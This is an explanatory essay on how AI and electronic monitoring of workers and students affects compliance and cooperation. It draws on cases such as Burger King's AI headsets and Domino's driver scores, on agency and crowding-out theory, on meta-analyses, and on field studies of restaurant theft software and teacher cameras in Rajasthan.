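# Compliance and Cooperation Under AI and Electronic Monitoring in Schools and Workplaces

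## What is the difference between complying with a monitor and cooperating with a rule?

Machine monitoring is the observation of people's conduct by software, sensors or AI, whether or not a human reads the results. Employers use it to track hours, location, speed, speech and output. Many schools use student activity monitoring, which is software that scans what students type, search, store or view on school accounts and devices. Workplace researchers mostly write about electronic performance monitoring, meaning technology that observes, records and analyses how people do their jobs. The use of software that also assigns the work, sets its pace, rates it or disciplines the people doing it is usually called algorithmic management. None of these terms is limited to AI. Machine monitoring includes both a card reader at a staff entrance and a language model that processes speech from a drive-through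 lane, and much of the best research is on simpler devices, closer to the card reader.

People install monitoring systems to enforce a rule or target that is meant to serve some purpose. Monitoring can make people follow the rule without necessarily serving that purpose, as in the case of a fast-food chain's new headsets.

In February 2026 Burger King's parent company, Restaurant Brands International, said it was testing headsets that run on OpenAI's technology in 500 US restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Staff hear an AI voice named Patty. Much of its job has little to do with monitoring staff. It recites recipes, and it alerts the manager when the drink machine runs low on Diet Coke or a customer reports a messy bathroom. But the system can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers. Thibault Roux,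 the company's digital chief, said managers can use the assistant to monitor how their location is doing, according to PC Gamer's *Say hello and thank you to Patty, Burger King's new AI chatbot*. eWeek's *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* reports that managers see aggregate data on how often staff use the phrases with customers.

The system counts phrases, but the company wants hospitality. The two overlap, since friendly people tend to say please, but they are different. A cashier who mutters "thank you" while already taking the next order adds one to the count, while a cashier who patiently talks a confused customer through the menu without using any of the listed phrases adds nothing. Burger King seems aware of the difference. It told Durbin that the key words are "one of many signals", that Patty is a coaching tool, and that the idea is "not about scoring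 individuals or enforcing scripts". That may well describe the test accurately, but a later manager could presumably change this policy without changing the headset.

### From sensor to sanction

Most monitoring systems follow the same sequence: sense, score, flag, decide, sanction. A device records something, and software converts the recording into a number or category and flags cases on the wrong side of a threshold. A person or another program then decides what the flag means, and a consequence follows, which might be a private conversation or the loss of a job.

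*AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) gives a worker's account of how monitoring leads from a score to discipline. Corrin Kearney delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas, where the store asked drivers to keep an app open on their phones during shifts. The app uses technology from Drivosity, which advertises its product as "GPS and AI", although a score of this kind would not need AI. It rates each trip from 0 to 100 on factors including acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and a leaderboard in the store shows the scores to the whole crew. Kearney says that drivers there must stay above 85, that managers write up anyone who falls below, and that these drivers are eventually locked out of the Domino's system. The account does not make clear whether a manager or the software triggers the lockout, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity responded to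 Waite's request for comment.

As a driver captain, Kearney has to write up other drivers, despite having found that the app doesn't account for the circumstances of a trip. A driver loses points for braking hard to avoid a collision, or for accelerating hard to merge onto a highway. A person stands between the flag and the sanction, but if that person must write up every score below 85, whoever chose that threshold has in effect already made the decision. By this account, Kearney exaggerates only slightly in saying that "Drivosity can effectively fire people." QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), a trade-press summary of the same reporting, adds that some fast-food systems produce individual scores and rankings that can influence scheduling, discipline and job security.

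In both restaurant chains, machines collect the data and score it, and people still make at least some of the decisions. At Burger King, a manager reads totals and, the company says, coaches. At Kearney's store, a manager acts on a cut-off. How much a person adds depends on whether they may look into the circumstances and overrule the score.

Machines make the largest difference to the first step of enforcement, detecting breaches. A supervisor who rides along on one delivery in a hundred will miss nearly every instance of speeding, while a phone in the car registers nearly all of them. Cheap sensors therefore sharply raise what economists call the detection probability, the chance that a given breach is noticed. If software also decided cases and imposed sanctions, an organisation could come close to perfect enforcement, in which it detects, prevents or punishes every or nearly every breach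 of a rule.

### How common monitoring is

The broadest employer figures come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They are based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, published by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu in 2025. The researchers listed fifteen uses of software, grouped into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. They count a firm as an adopter if it uses software in at least one of these ways.

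| Share of firms with at least one tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy, Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the fifteen | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

These numbers are high partly because the definition is wide, as the OECD itself points out. It includes software that allocates work schedules and tools that collect data on workers without processing it, and many of the tools contain no AI. The gap between the monitoring and evaluating rows is more informative than the overall figures. Outside the United States, firms are much more willing to use software to monitor workers than to evaluate them. They are even less willing to use it to punish them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance, while 23% had tools for rewarding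 good performance. Sixty per cent of managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, which suggests that managers still make some decisions themselves. Their most common worry, raised by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision went wrong.

Surveyed workers give a more modest picture. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed people in every EU member state in 2024 and 2025, with 70,316 respondents according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that automatic systems record the working hours of 37% of EU workers, and that 36% use track cards that log when they enter, leave or move about. Cameras monitor the activities of 14%, and a similar share have their internet use monitored. Every other form of digital monitoring reaches about a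 tenth of workers or fewer. Algorithmic management is also measured, with automatic systems assigning shifts to 24% of workers and tasks to 21%. Only 2% are subject to strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management.

The two surveys are compatible. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter even if it uses only one tool in one department, and most of that firm's staff might truthfully tell a European interviewer that no such tool affects them. The worker survey is the better guide to how many people are monitored, and the employer survey to how many organisations have the tools to do it. Neither survey measures AI monitoring separately.

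Monitoring is closer to universal in American schools. *Hand in Hand*, a report on the 2024-25 school year by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, describes student activity monitoring as ubiquitous. Eighty-eight per cent of teachers say their school uses such software, according to *CDT Research Uncovers Widespread Use of Questionable Technologies in K-12 Schools*, the organisation's summary of a survey taken after students had taken up generative AI. Only 45% of parents know that their child's school uses it. The 88% is a share of teachers, so it does not measure the proportion of students monitored or how many of the products rely on AI.

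### Compliance, cooperation and four tests

Compliance means satisfying a rule or measure because one expects a check or a penalty. Cooperation means serving the rule's purpose, even when nobody checks. The behavior can be identical in both cases. For example, if one driver passes a school at the legal speed because a tracking app is running and another does so because children are nearby, their GPS records won't show the difference in motive.

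Complying with a monitor and cooperating with a rule differ in the person's reasons, which are hard to observe. Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for the reasons someone has for doing the right thing apart from any reward or penalty. Some argue that outside control can weaken those reasons, an effect known as crowding out. If they are right, monitoring might turn someone who cooperates with a rule into someone who only complies with the monitor, and the monitoring record would not show the change.

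The problem is worse when the measure conflicts with the purpose of the work. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist who adjusted medication for patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, often through an interpreter. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, and questioned in performance reviews why she took so long with each patient. This is one side of a dispute, and Duong says the clinic later ended her employment. If her account is right, she was cooperating with the clinic's purpose while failing to comply with its measure. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Kirstie Ball, who researches management at the University of St Andrews, asks employers, "Are you measuring what you think you're measuring?"

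A dashboard doesn't show why people act as they do, so it helps to look at what they do in situations where compliance and cooperation would lead to different conduct. Four questions are the most useful for telling the two apart, and the monitor's data is not enough to fully answer any of them.

One way to tell compliance from cooperation is to see whether the conduct persists when monitoring stops. If Burger King switched off its headset phrase counter and staff stopped saying thank you within two weeks, the headset would have produced brittle compliance, the kind that fades when monitoring ends, weakens or becomes possible to evade. Switching off the counter also ends the record, so a researcher would need customer ratings or mystery shoppers to detect the change. Even if staff kept saying thank you, that would not prove cooperation, because they might do so out of habit or because they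 doubted that the counter was really off.

One difference is whether the behavior spreads to tasks that nobody monitors. A cashier who has come to care about hospitality will probably also wipe a table that no manager inspects. A cashier who is only trying to raise the count of hospitality phrases may neglect the tables, since the extra attention to phrases has to be taken from other work. An employer who looks only at the phrase count would see improvement in both cases.

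Gaming a measure means raising the measured result without serving the measure's purpose. A driver who brakes late to protect a score above 85 is gaming the score, perhaps reluctantly, and making the road more dangerous. Judging whether driving has become safer therefore requires the number of crashes per mile, since scores can rise without any gain in safety.

*Do people volunteer problems and mistakes?* No rule covers everything, so organisations depend on staff and students to speak up about a faulty fryer, a near miss on the road or a friend in trouble. People who expect a penalty for every recorded fault have a reason to keep quiet. This is also the hardest of the four to judge from numbers, because if reports of mistakes double after a firm installs monitors, staff may be making more mistakes or admitting to more of them.

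A lorry driver who keeps to the speed limit only because of a speed logger would stop doing so if the logger were removed, but pedestrians are still safer while it runs. Compliance may be enough for rules like this, where the measure is close to the purpose and the monitor is cheap to keep running. It is much less satisfactory for hospitality, patient care or learning, where the measure captures only a small part of what the rule is for.

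### Terms from the research

In a *randomised experiment*, researchers use a lottery to decide who works under monitoring. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so any later difference between them must come from the monitoring or from chance. Laboratory studies usually work this way, but employers seldom allow it. Laboratory results may not apply to workplaces, because a student who types for an hour for a small fee is in a rather different position from a driver with rent to pay.

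Large organisations install things in stages, so a *staggered rollout comparison* compares sites that already have a system with sites still waiting for it. Suppose complaints fall from 20 to 14 per 10,000 orders in the restaurants that receive headsets in March, and from 20 to 17 over the same months in those that must wait until September. The estimated effect of the headsets is a fall of three, not six, because complaints were dropping anyway. The method assumes that without the headsets, complaints would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption fails if, for example, the chain began with its worst restaurants, which had the most room to improve on their own.

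The *correlation r* measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of 0.1 corresponds to 1% and an r of 0.5 to 25%. A correlation alone cannot show what causes what. For example, firms may install monitors where work is already going badly, which would make the monitors look harmful. An r near zero across many workplaces may also hide gains in some and losses in others.

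The *standard deviation* measures how widely results spread around their average. If drivers' scores average 88 with a standard deviation of 5 and follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of drivers score between 83 and 93. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations to compare studies that measure different things, such as parcels per hour and exam marks. A one-point gain in driving score would be 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a driver from the middle of the original ranking to above about 58% of it.

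## Why might being watched raise effort, and why might it lower it?

The usual economic case for monitoring comes from agency theory, which studies relationships where one party (the principal, such as an employer) relies on the effort of another (the agent, such as an employee) and cannot fully observe it. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth g to a worker, in time saved or trouble avoided. The employer notices a breach with probability p, and then imposes a penalty worth F. A worker who cares about nothing else, and who neither likes nor dislikes risk, will keep the rule if

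pF ≥ g

To deter a worker from breaking a rule, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the employer has to catch one breach in four. If the penalty is only 20, it has to catch one in two. Cheap sensors raise the chance of catching a breach, so an employer can enforce a rule without harsher penalties. Deterrence depends on how likely workers think they are to be caught, so a dummy camera works until staff find out it is fake, and a camera they don't know about has no effect.

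Plenty of people keep rules even when p is zero, so the inequality needs another term. Let m stand for a worker's own motivation to keep the rule, in the same units as g. The worker now complies if

m + pF ≥ g

If monitoring doesn't change workers' intrinsic motivation, m, it can only help. If it lowers m, the employer gains the incentive from the expected penalty, pF, but loses some of the motivation workers had without monitoring.

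Suppose three workers have their own motivation to comply, m, of 12, 8 and 3, while the gain from breaking the rule, g, is 10 and the penalty, F, is 40. Without monitoring, only the first complies. A system that catches a quarter of breaches adds an expected penalty of 10 to each worker's reason to comply, so if m stays the same, all three comply. But if monitoring also lowers each worker's m by 4, the values fall to 8, 4 and −1. (A negative m means the worker would break the rule out of resentment, even for no gain.) Adding 10 gives 18, 14 and 9, so only the first two comply.

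| Workers complying, out of three | Before monitoring | During | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring leaves m alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Monitoring lowers m, but only while it runs | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring lowers m for good | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An employer looking only at the "during" column would be pleased in all three cases. If the system caught 27.5% of breaches instead of 25%, and the extra detection did no further harm to motivation, the third worker would comply too, and the damage would be completely hidden. A temporary loss of motivation can be distinguished from a lasting one only when monitoring ends. Compliance then returns to one in three if the loss was temporary and drops to none if it was lasting.

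### When the monitor sees only part of the job

Monitoring can do harm even if it doesn't change people's motivation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. They also mention in a footnote a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

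Their model assumes that workers can move their attention freely between tasks. It also drops the common assumption that all work is unpleasant, so people will happily work up to some limit for a fixed wage. Within that limit, they don't mind how they divide their time, so they are willing to follow the employer's preference. Once one task is rewarded and another is not, they start to care how they divide their time.

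Suppose a teacher works 8 hours a day, and the value of her teaching is the hours she spends on tested skills multiplied by the hours she spends on reasoning, which no test covers. On a fixed salary she splits the day evenly, and the value is 4 × 4 = 16. The school then introduces a bonus for test results. She now works 10 hours, with 9 on tested skills and 1 on reasoning, and the value falls to 9 × 1 = 9. Her students are worse off even though she is working harder and her measured input has more than doubled. This example understates the effect in the model, where any bonus at all would move her entirely to tested skills and reduce the value to zero.

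Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when work is worth nothing without a task that can't be measured, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentive for the measurable task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. More generally, the harder it is to measure the tasks that compete for a worker's attention, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that an employer can measure. Their paper is about pay, but a penalty attached to a monitored score would also draw attention away from unmeasured tasks.

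The result depends on the tasks competing for a person's effort. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, rewarding the basic skills helps both. An employer can also redesign the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence was indirect. For example, they cite research showing that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, where each person's sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory, but it is evidence about contracts and doesn't show how people behave when they are monitored.

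### When monitoring signals distrust

In the teacher example, monitoring changes the direction of the teacher's effort but not her willingness to work. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort*, argued that monitoring can reduce the willingness itself. He assumed that employers and employees often have a psychological contract, an unwritten understanding that goes beyond the exchange of work for money. Employees who believe in such a contract take tighter monitoring as a sign of distrust and respond by working less. Frey expected this crowding-out effect to outweigh the disciplining effect of agency theory in personal relationships, and the reverse in abstract ones, such as a competitive market, where there is little trust to lose.

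Psychologists offer a somewhat different mechanism, in which rewards and sanctions that feel controlling reduce people's sense that they are acting by their own choice. If the harm from machine monitoring comes from distrust, it should depend on who installed the system and why. If it comes from people feeling they have less choice, even a system installed for a good reason could do harm.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the effect of control in a laboratory game with no AI. An agent held 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two points for each one given up. The principal could first impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game, or leave the choice open. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, even though a minimum would make a purely selfish agent give more. For example,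 an agent who would freely have given 30 points might give only 15 under a minimum of 10. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a signal of distrust. Tighter control did not steadily raise or lower the principal's earnings, since a high enough minimum can make up for the lost generosity.

This experiment involved no monitoring. The agent could not go below the minimum, so there was no chance of detection and no penalty. Although the experiment is often cited against monitoring, it is better evidence about how people respond to visible distrust than about cameras or tracking software.

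The effect also looks smaller in later work. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with the lower minimums. They again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel out what the minimum secured. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists the outcome as "mixed".

### An experiment with real audits

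A laboratory study in Lyon came closer to workplace monitoring, because the principal chose a detection probability and the agent did an actual task. Dickinson and Villeval recruited 182 students and ran 20 rounds in each session. These figures come from their 2004 working paper, *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort*, which preceded their 2008 journal article. The principal was a person and the software only carried out random audits, so again there was no AI.

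In each round the agent had one minute to climb a hidden curve on a screen, clicking to reveal it step by step. The target was a height of 75 out of 100. Agents could always reach 40 for free, but reaching 75 usually meant buying fast steps, at an average cost of 20 points. The principal chose a probability of audit between 0 and 1, and high probabilities cost the principal money. An agent earned 100 points if there was no audit or if the audit found that the agent had reached the target, and 60 points if the audit found a height between 40 and 75. Falling short saved about 20 points and risked losing 40, so by the inequality pF ≥ g, a selfish agent should aim for the target only if the probability of audit was at least 0.5.

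Dickinson and Villeval also varied how well principals and agents knew each other and how principals were paid. In half the rounds, they were strangers and changed partners every time. In the other half, pairs stayed together and sat side by side, after talking for five minutes about their families, hobbies and holidays. In some sessions the principal earned more when the agent climbed higher, and in others the principal received a flat fee.

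Monitoring mostly worked as agency theory implies, with more agents reaching the target as audits became more likely. But people were more willing to work than the theory assumes. About a quarter of agents reached the target even when the principal chose not to audit at all, although principals made that choice in only 53 of 1,820 rounds. Nearly a third reached it when the audit probability was between 0.1 and 0.3, too low to make the target worthwhile for a selfish agent.

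Crowding out appeared only when the pair knew each other and the principal profited from the agent's effort. In the other conditions, each increase of 0.1 in the audit probability went with about 1.1 extra points of height, but in this group the gain was almost zero. Without monitoring, agents who knew a profiting principal climbed about 4 points higher than strangers did, and that lead was gone by an audit probability of about 0.4. So in this experiment monitoring removed the extra effort that came with knowing the principal, but the estimates do not show that it made people work less overall.

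Even this result is open to question, because principals chose how much to monitor and tended to monitor more after a poor round. Among fixed pairs, low effort may have caused some of the monitoring rather than resulted from it. That can't fully explain the pattern, which did not appear among fixed pairs whose principal earned a flat fee, even though those principals also reacted to poor rounds. The published article, *Does monitoring decrease work effort* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2008), keeps the main conclusion that most agents work harder when monitored and that crowding out begins only above a certain level of monitoring.

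The flat-fee result suggests that agents minded monitoring when it looked like a way to get more out of them but accepted it when the principal had nothing to gain. In a workplace, a speed logger used to protect pedestrians might therefore harm drivers' motivation less than an identical one used to shorten delivery times.

### Legitimacy and fair procedure

So far we have treated m as something that monitoring either lowers or leaves unchanged, but an organisation may also be able to raise it. In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, the psychologist Tyler (2005) compares two strategies for getting employees to follow rules. "Command and control" relies on surveillance and sanctions, while "self-regulation" relies on employees' own ethical judgments about the organisation. Tyler concentrates on two of these judgments: whether the organisation is entitled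 to have people obey its rules (legitimacy), and whether those rules agree with the employee's own moral values.

Tyler argues that both judgments depend mainly on whether employees think the organisation makes and applies its rules through fair procedures. This suggests that the design of a monitoring system matters as well as its reach. On Tyler's account, drivers in the Domino's store described earlier might have stayed more willing to follow the rules if they could have explained a hard stop to someone with the power to cancel the write-up.

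People who feel wronged may harm their employer as well as cut their effort to the minimum. Tyler suggests that some employees who steal from their employer don't see it as immoral, because they think they are restoring a fair balance. They resemble the third worker in the example, whose own motivation had fallen below zero.

Tyler separates ordinary rule-following from "voluntary deference", which means following rules even when nobody is around to check. This distinction is very close to the one between compliance and cooperation. He and Steven Blader measured both kinds of rule-following in two employee surveys, which they summarised in an article for New York University's Stern School of Business. The first drew 540 responses from one division of a multinational bank. The second covered employees across many US industries, and the researchers also asked supervisors to rate how well some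 of them followed rules. Respondents said how often they followed rules, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they ignored them. They also answered questions about legitimacy, shared values, the chance that a supervisor would notice, and the consequences of being caught.

In the bank, legitimacy and shared values predicted compliance, deference and not breaking rules better than detection and sanctions did. In the second survey, they were still the better predictors of deference and not breaking rules, but detection and sanctions better predicted employees' self-reported compliance. Blader and Tyler had not expected this, but it would fit the idea that monitoring produces compliance while legitimacy produces cooperation.

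These are correlations, however. Someone who is generally satisfied at work may both call the company legitimate and claim to follow its rules, without one causing the other. Researchers on policing, where Tyler's ideas have had the most influence, have argued about this for years. *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, by Nagin and Telep, reviews newer studies and still finds no good evidence that fairer treatment raises legitimacy and thereby makes people obey the law. Posch's doctoral thesis, which includes several randomised experiments, finds that fair procedure does play a central causal role. But most of those experiments recruited participants online, and what people say online about cooperating with the police is weak evidence of how employees behave when nobody is checking.

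### What each theory predicts

The four theories predict different outcomes on the four tests of cooperation. The table assumes a monitoring system that works as intended while it is on, and a penalty for bad results.

| | Conduct after monitoring stops | Tasks nobody monitors | Score compared with real purpose | Volunteering mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency theory, one task | Returns to its old level | Not part of the theory | Rise together, if the score captures the job | Less, if an admission brings a penalty |
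| Several tasks | Returns to the old division of effort | Neglected, unless they help with the monitored task | Score rises while the purpose may suffer | Less, if reporting takes time from the measured task |
| Crowding out | Falls below its old level, if the loss lasts | Worse, if resentment spreads | Score may hold up while people withhold goodwill | Less, since people stop doing favours |
| Legitimacy | Persists, if people think the system fair | Good, if people think the organisation fair | Little gaming | More, if people expect a fair hearing |

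Two of these theories could explain why workers neglect unmonitored tasks, so the neglect alone is little help in identifying the cause. Burger King's cashiers might stop wiping tables because the headset counts only phrases, or because they resent being counted. If the company switched the counter off, cashiers who had only shifted their attention to the phrases would go back to wiping tables, but resentful ones might not.

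## Does machine monitoring improve conduct while it is switched on?

Averaged across studies, machine monitoring makes almost no difference to how well people work and makes them slightly more stressed. Two teams of psychologists independently found this in meta-analyses, which combine the estimates from many studies and give more weight to the precise ones. But some field studies have found large gains, including one of American restaurants that used software to detect theft and one of Indian village schools where teachers' pay depended on time-stamped photographs of them in class.

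### The average effect

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people, including laboratory volunteers, call-centre staff, office workers and police officers on patrol. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive behaviour* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies. Counterproductive behaviour here means breaking an employer's norms, for example by loafing online, wasting resources or humiliating colleagues. The 95% interval in the table is the range of average correlations that fits the data reasonably well.

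| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% interval | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 | 9,497 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 | 8,194 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 | 3,258 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 | 2,815 |

Very little of this research concerns AI. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, the oldest is from 1986, and most took place in laboratories or call centres.

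A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small, but it can still mean a fair number of people are affected. Suppose a firm monitors 500 of its 1,000 staff, and stress follows a bell curve. About 272 of the monitored staff would be more stressed than the firm's median, compared with 228 of the others. For performance, even the top of the interval, 0.03, would be a tiny gain. If call handlers average 50 calls a day with a standard deviation of 10, the gain would be about half a call a day.

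Siegel and his co-authors add that small effects may build up, since many people work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people may also get used to being monitored. König, one of the three co-authors, told Scientific American that workers might briefly do better under monitoring but tend to return to their normal routines.

Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of settings lie between −0.11 and 0.09. The correlation with stress varies more, and if it also follows a bell curve, monitoring is associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings.

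Employers often install monitoring to prevent counterproductive behaviour, but these studies link it to more such behaviour. This fits Frey's argument that people who feel distrusted give less in return. However, only one of the samples came from a laboratory, and the studies relied on employees' reports about themselves or their colleagues. Firms with more misconduct also have more reason to monitor, so misconduct may be causing the monitoring.

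### Transparency, invasiveness, targets and feedback

An earlier version of Ravid's paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, breaks down the results by type of monitoring. Across 73 samples and 17,512 people, it found a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and task performance. The larger published analysis does not support that finding, so the earlier version is a better guide to attitudes than to performance.

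Staff who knew more about how and why their employer monitored them had better attitudes to their work (a correlation of 0.24) and were more likely to think their treatment fair (0.22). There is little evidence that this transparency also improves performance. The correlation was 0.10, but it came from only five samples and its interval included zero.

More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22). Ravid and colleagues count monitoring as more invasive when it tracks people in more ways, collects data on individuals instead of groups, or gives people less control over it. The performance estimate comes from six samples with 1,153 people, and its interval runs from −0.42 to −0.01, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. These studies compared one kind of monitoring with another, so they show that a lighter system may do less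 harm than a more invasive one, but not that it does better than no monitoring.

Monitoring was associated with more stress when it was meant to appraise staff, when it was meant to improve safety or administration, and when it had no specific stated purpose. It also made little difference whether the system tracked the task or the person, or whether it collected data continuously. But none of the studies that measured stress covered monitoring meant only to develop staff's skills, so a coaching tool might be less stressful.

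Siegel's team found that the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 when monitoring came with performance targets and −0.08 when it did not, but the figure for targets rests on just two samples with 120 people. Targets made no visible difference to performance. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it did not, and satisfaction was also lower with feedback. The correlation with performance was slightly better with feedback, at 0.05, but the interval again included zero. An earlier meta-analysis, Carroll (2006), was more favourable and found a positive correlation between monitoring with feedback and performance.

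The stress result is weak evidence against feedback because it may reflect the difference between laboratories and real jobs. All eleven samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces.

The average correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in field studies. For performance, the averages were −0.03 and 0.04, neither clearly different from zero. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they made paper aeroplanes. Their wages and careers did not depend on the results, so it is not surprising that monitoring caused little stress.

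The field studies are realistic, but Siegel's team found only three that were experiments. In one, airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a target to meet. Nearly all the other field studies compared monitored with unmonitored workers or asked people how much monitoring they experienced, and neither method can establish what caused the difference.

### Could opposite effects cancel out?

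*Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) reviewed the wider literature and reached much the same conclusion as the meta-analyses, that monitoring has a neutral effect on performance overall and is associated with slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes. König suggests the correlations may be small because monitoring has opposing effects that partly cancel out.

Liu and colleagues studied responses to monitoring in an online experiment with 240 people, a survey of 224 employees and a ten-day diary study of 96 more. They argue that monitoring makes people feel treated as objects, which leads both to hostility and to efforts to deal with the problem. Hostility was associated with rudeness at work and lower performance, while efforts to deal with the problem were associated with higher performance. Employees who had negotiated personal opportunities to develop their skills made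 more of these efforts and showed fewer of the harmful effects.

If this is right, workers may be responding to the monitor even when the average effect is zero, and an employer might improve the balance by changing how it treats staff. But most of the people in these studies answered questions at work or in a diary and were not randomly assigned to feel hostile or determined, so the two pathways are less certain than the near-zero average they are meant to explain.

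Newer monitoring systems also make automated decisions. Moritz and Pomrehn, in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 73 samples totaling 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust. The size of the difference depended on the kind of decision. The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether staff behave differently when an algorithm makes decisions about them.

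### Theft in restaurants

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants from five American chains between 2010 and 2012. Each restaurant adopted Restaurant Guard, a program that searched sales records for signs that servers were stealing and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers it flagged. The researchers describe the program's proprietary algorithms as information technology and not as AI.

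The most common trick in the data was the "wagon wheel". A customer pays cash for a soda, and the server uses the till system to move that soda to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same drink. The server then reprints the first bill without the soda and keeps the money paid for it. To avoid false accusations, the program flagged only blatant cases.

The chains installed the program at different times, so the researchers could use a staggered rollout comparison. The vendor's installation team set the dates to fit its own schedule, and they had little relation to earlier theft or revenue. The vendor also ran its algorithms on old sales records, so the researchers could see theft from before managers had any reports. As a check, the researchers randomly assigned false adoption dates to the restaurants 60 times. For any outcome, at most two of the 60 runs produced a significant result,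 and those results were much smaller than the effects estimated with the true dates.

After adoption, flagged theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Total revenue rose by far more, $2,975 a week, or about 7%. Drink sales rose by 10.5%, and average tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from 14.8% of the bill. The gains did not fade over the first three months, and the researchers did not trace them separately after that.

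Firing thieves produced few of these gains. The same servers stole less and sold more once the program was in place. Most managers Pierce and his co-authors interviewed were reluctant to fire people, because they would lose so many staff, and seem to have told staff about the program instead. Servers with flagged thefts in their past became more likely to leave, but they did not tend to leave in the two weeks after a report, which suggests that they quit rather than being fired. The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) still concludes that changed behaviour mattered more than turnover.

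Revenue rose by more than a hundred times the fall in flagged theft. Some of the increase may come from a drop in theft that the program was set too cautiously to flag, since sales that servers used to hide would now appear in the records. Pierce and colleagues also think that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips by selling more drinks and giving better service. Managers may have had more time to improve the food and service. The study's data can't separate these explanations or show whether staff began to steal in other ways, such as by taking food home.

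If the servers did work harder for tips, this is a fortunate case of the multitask problem described by Holmstrom and Milgrom. The program monitored theft but not hospitality, which customers were already paying for through tips. Servers who stopped stealing therefore had a reason to put more effort into hospitality, which the restaurant also wanted. This is self-interest more than cooperation, and a restaurant whose staff earn a flat wage might see less theft without better service.

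### Cameras in village schools

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes a randomised experiment with Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organisation that runs small schools in rural Rajasthan. Each school had one teacher, so it closed when the teacher was absent. Before the experiment, 44% of teachers were absent on the day of an unannounced visit.

In September 2003 Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools and used 56 others for comparison. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. Teachers could not alter the date and time stamped on the photographs. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Seva Mandir collected the film every two months, and no AI was involved.

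Pay for teachers with cameras depended on the photographs. They received 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' attendance and 50 more for each additional day. Comparison teachers received a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Seva Mandir reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence, but it dismissed nobody during the study.

Researchers from outside Seva Mandir visited every school once a month without warning. Over 30 months, they found 21% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. They also found little gaming of the cameras. Of the 1,337 cases with both a visit and camera data for the same day, only 4% involved a teacher who was missing during the visit but appeared in valid photographs before and after it.

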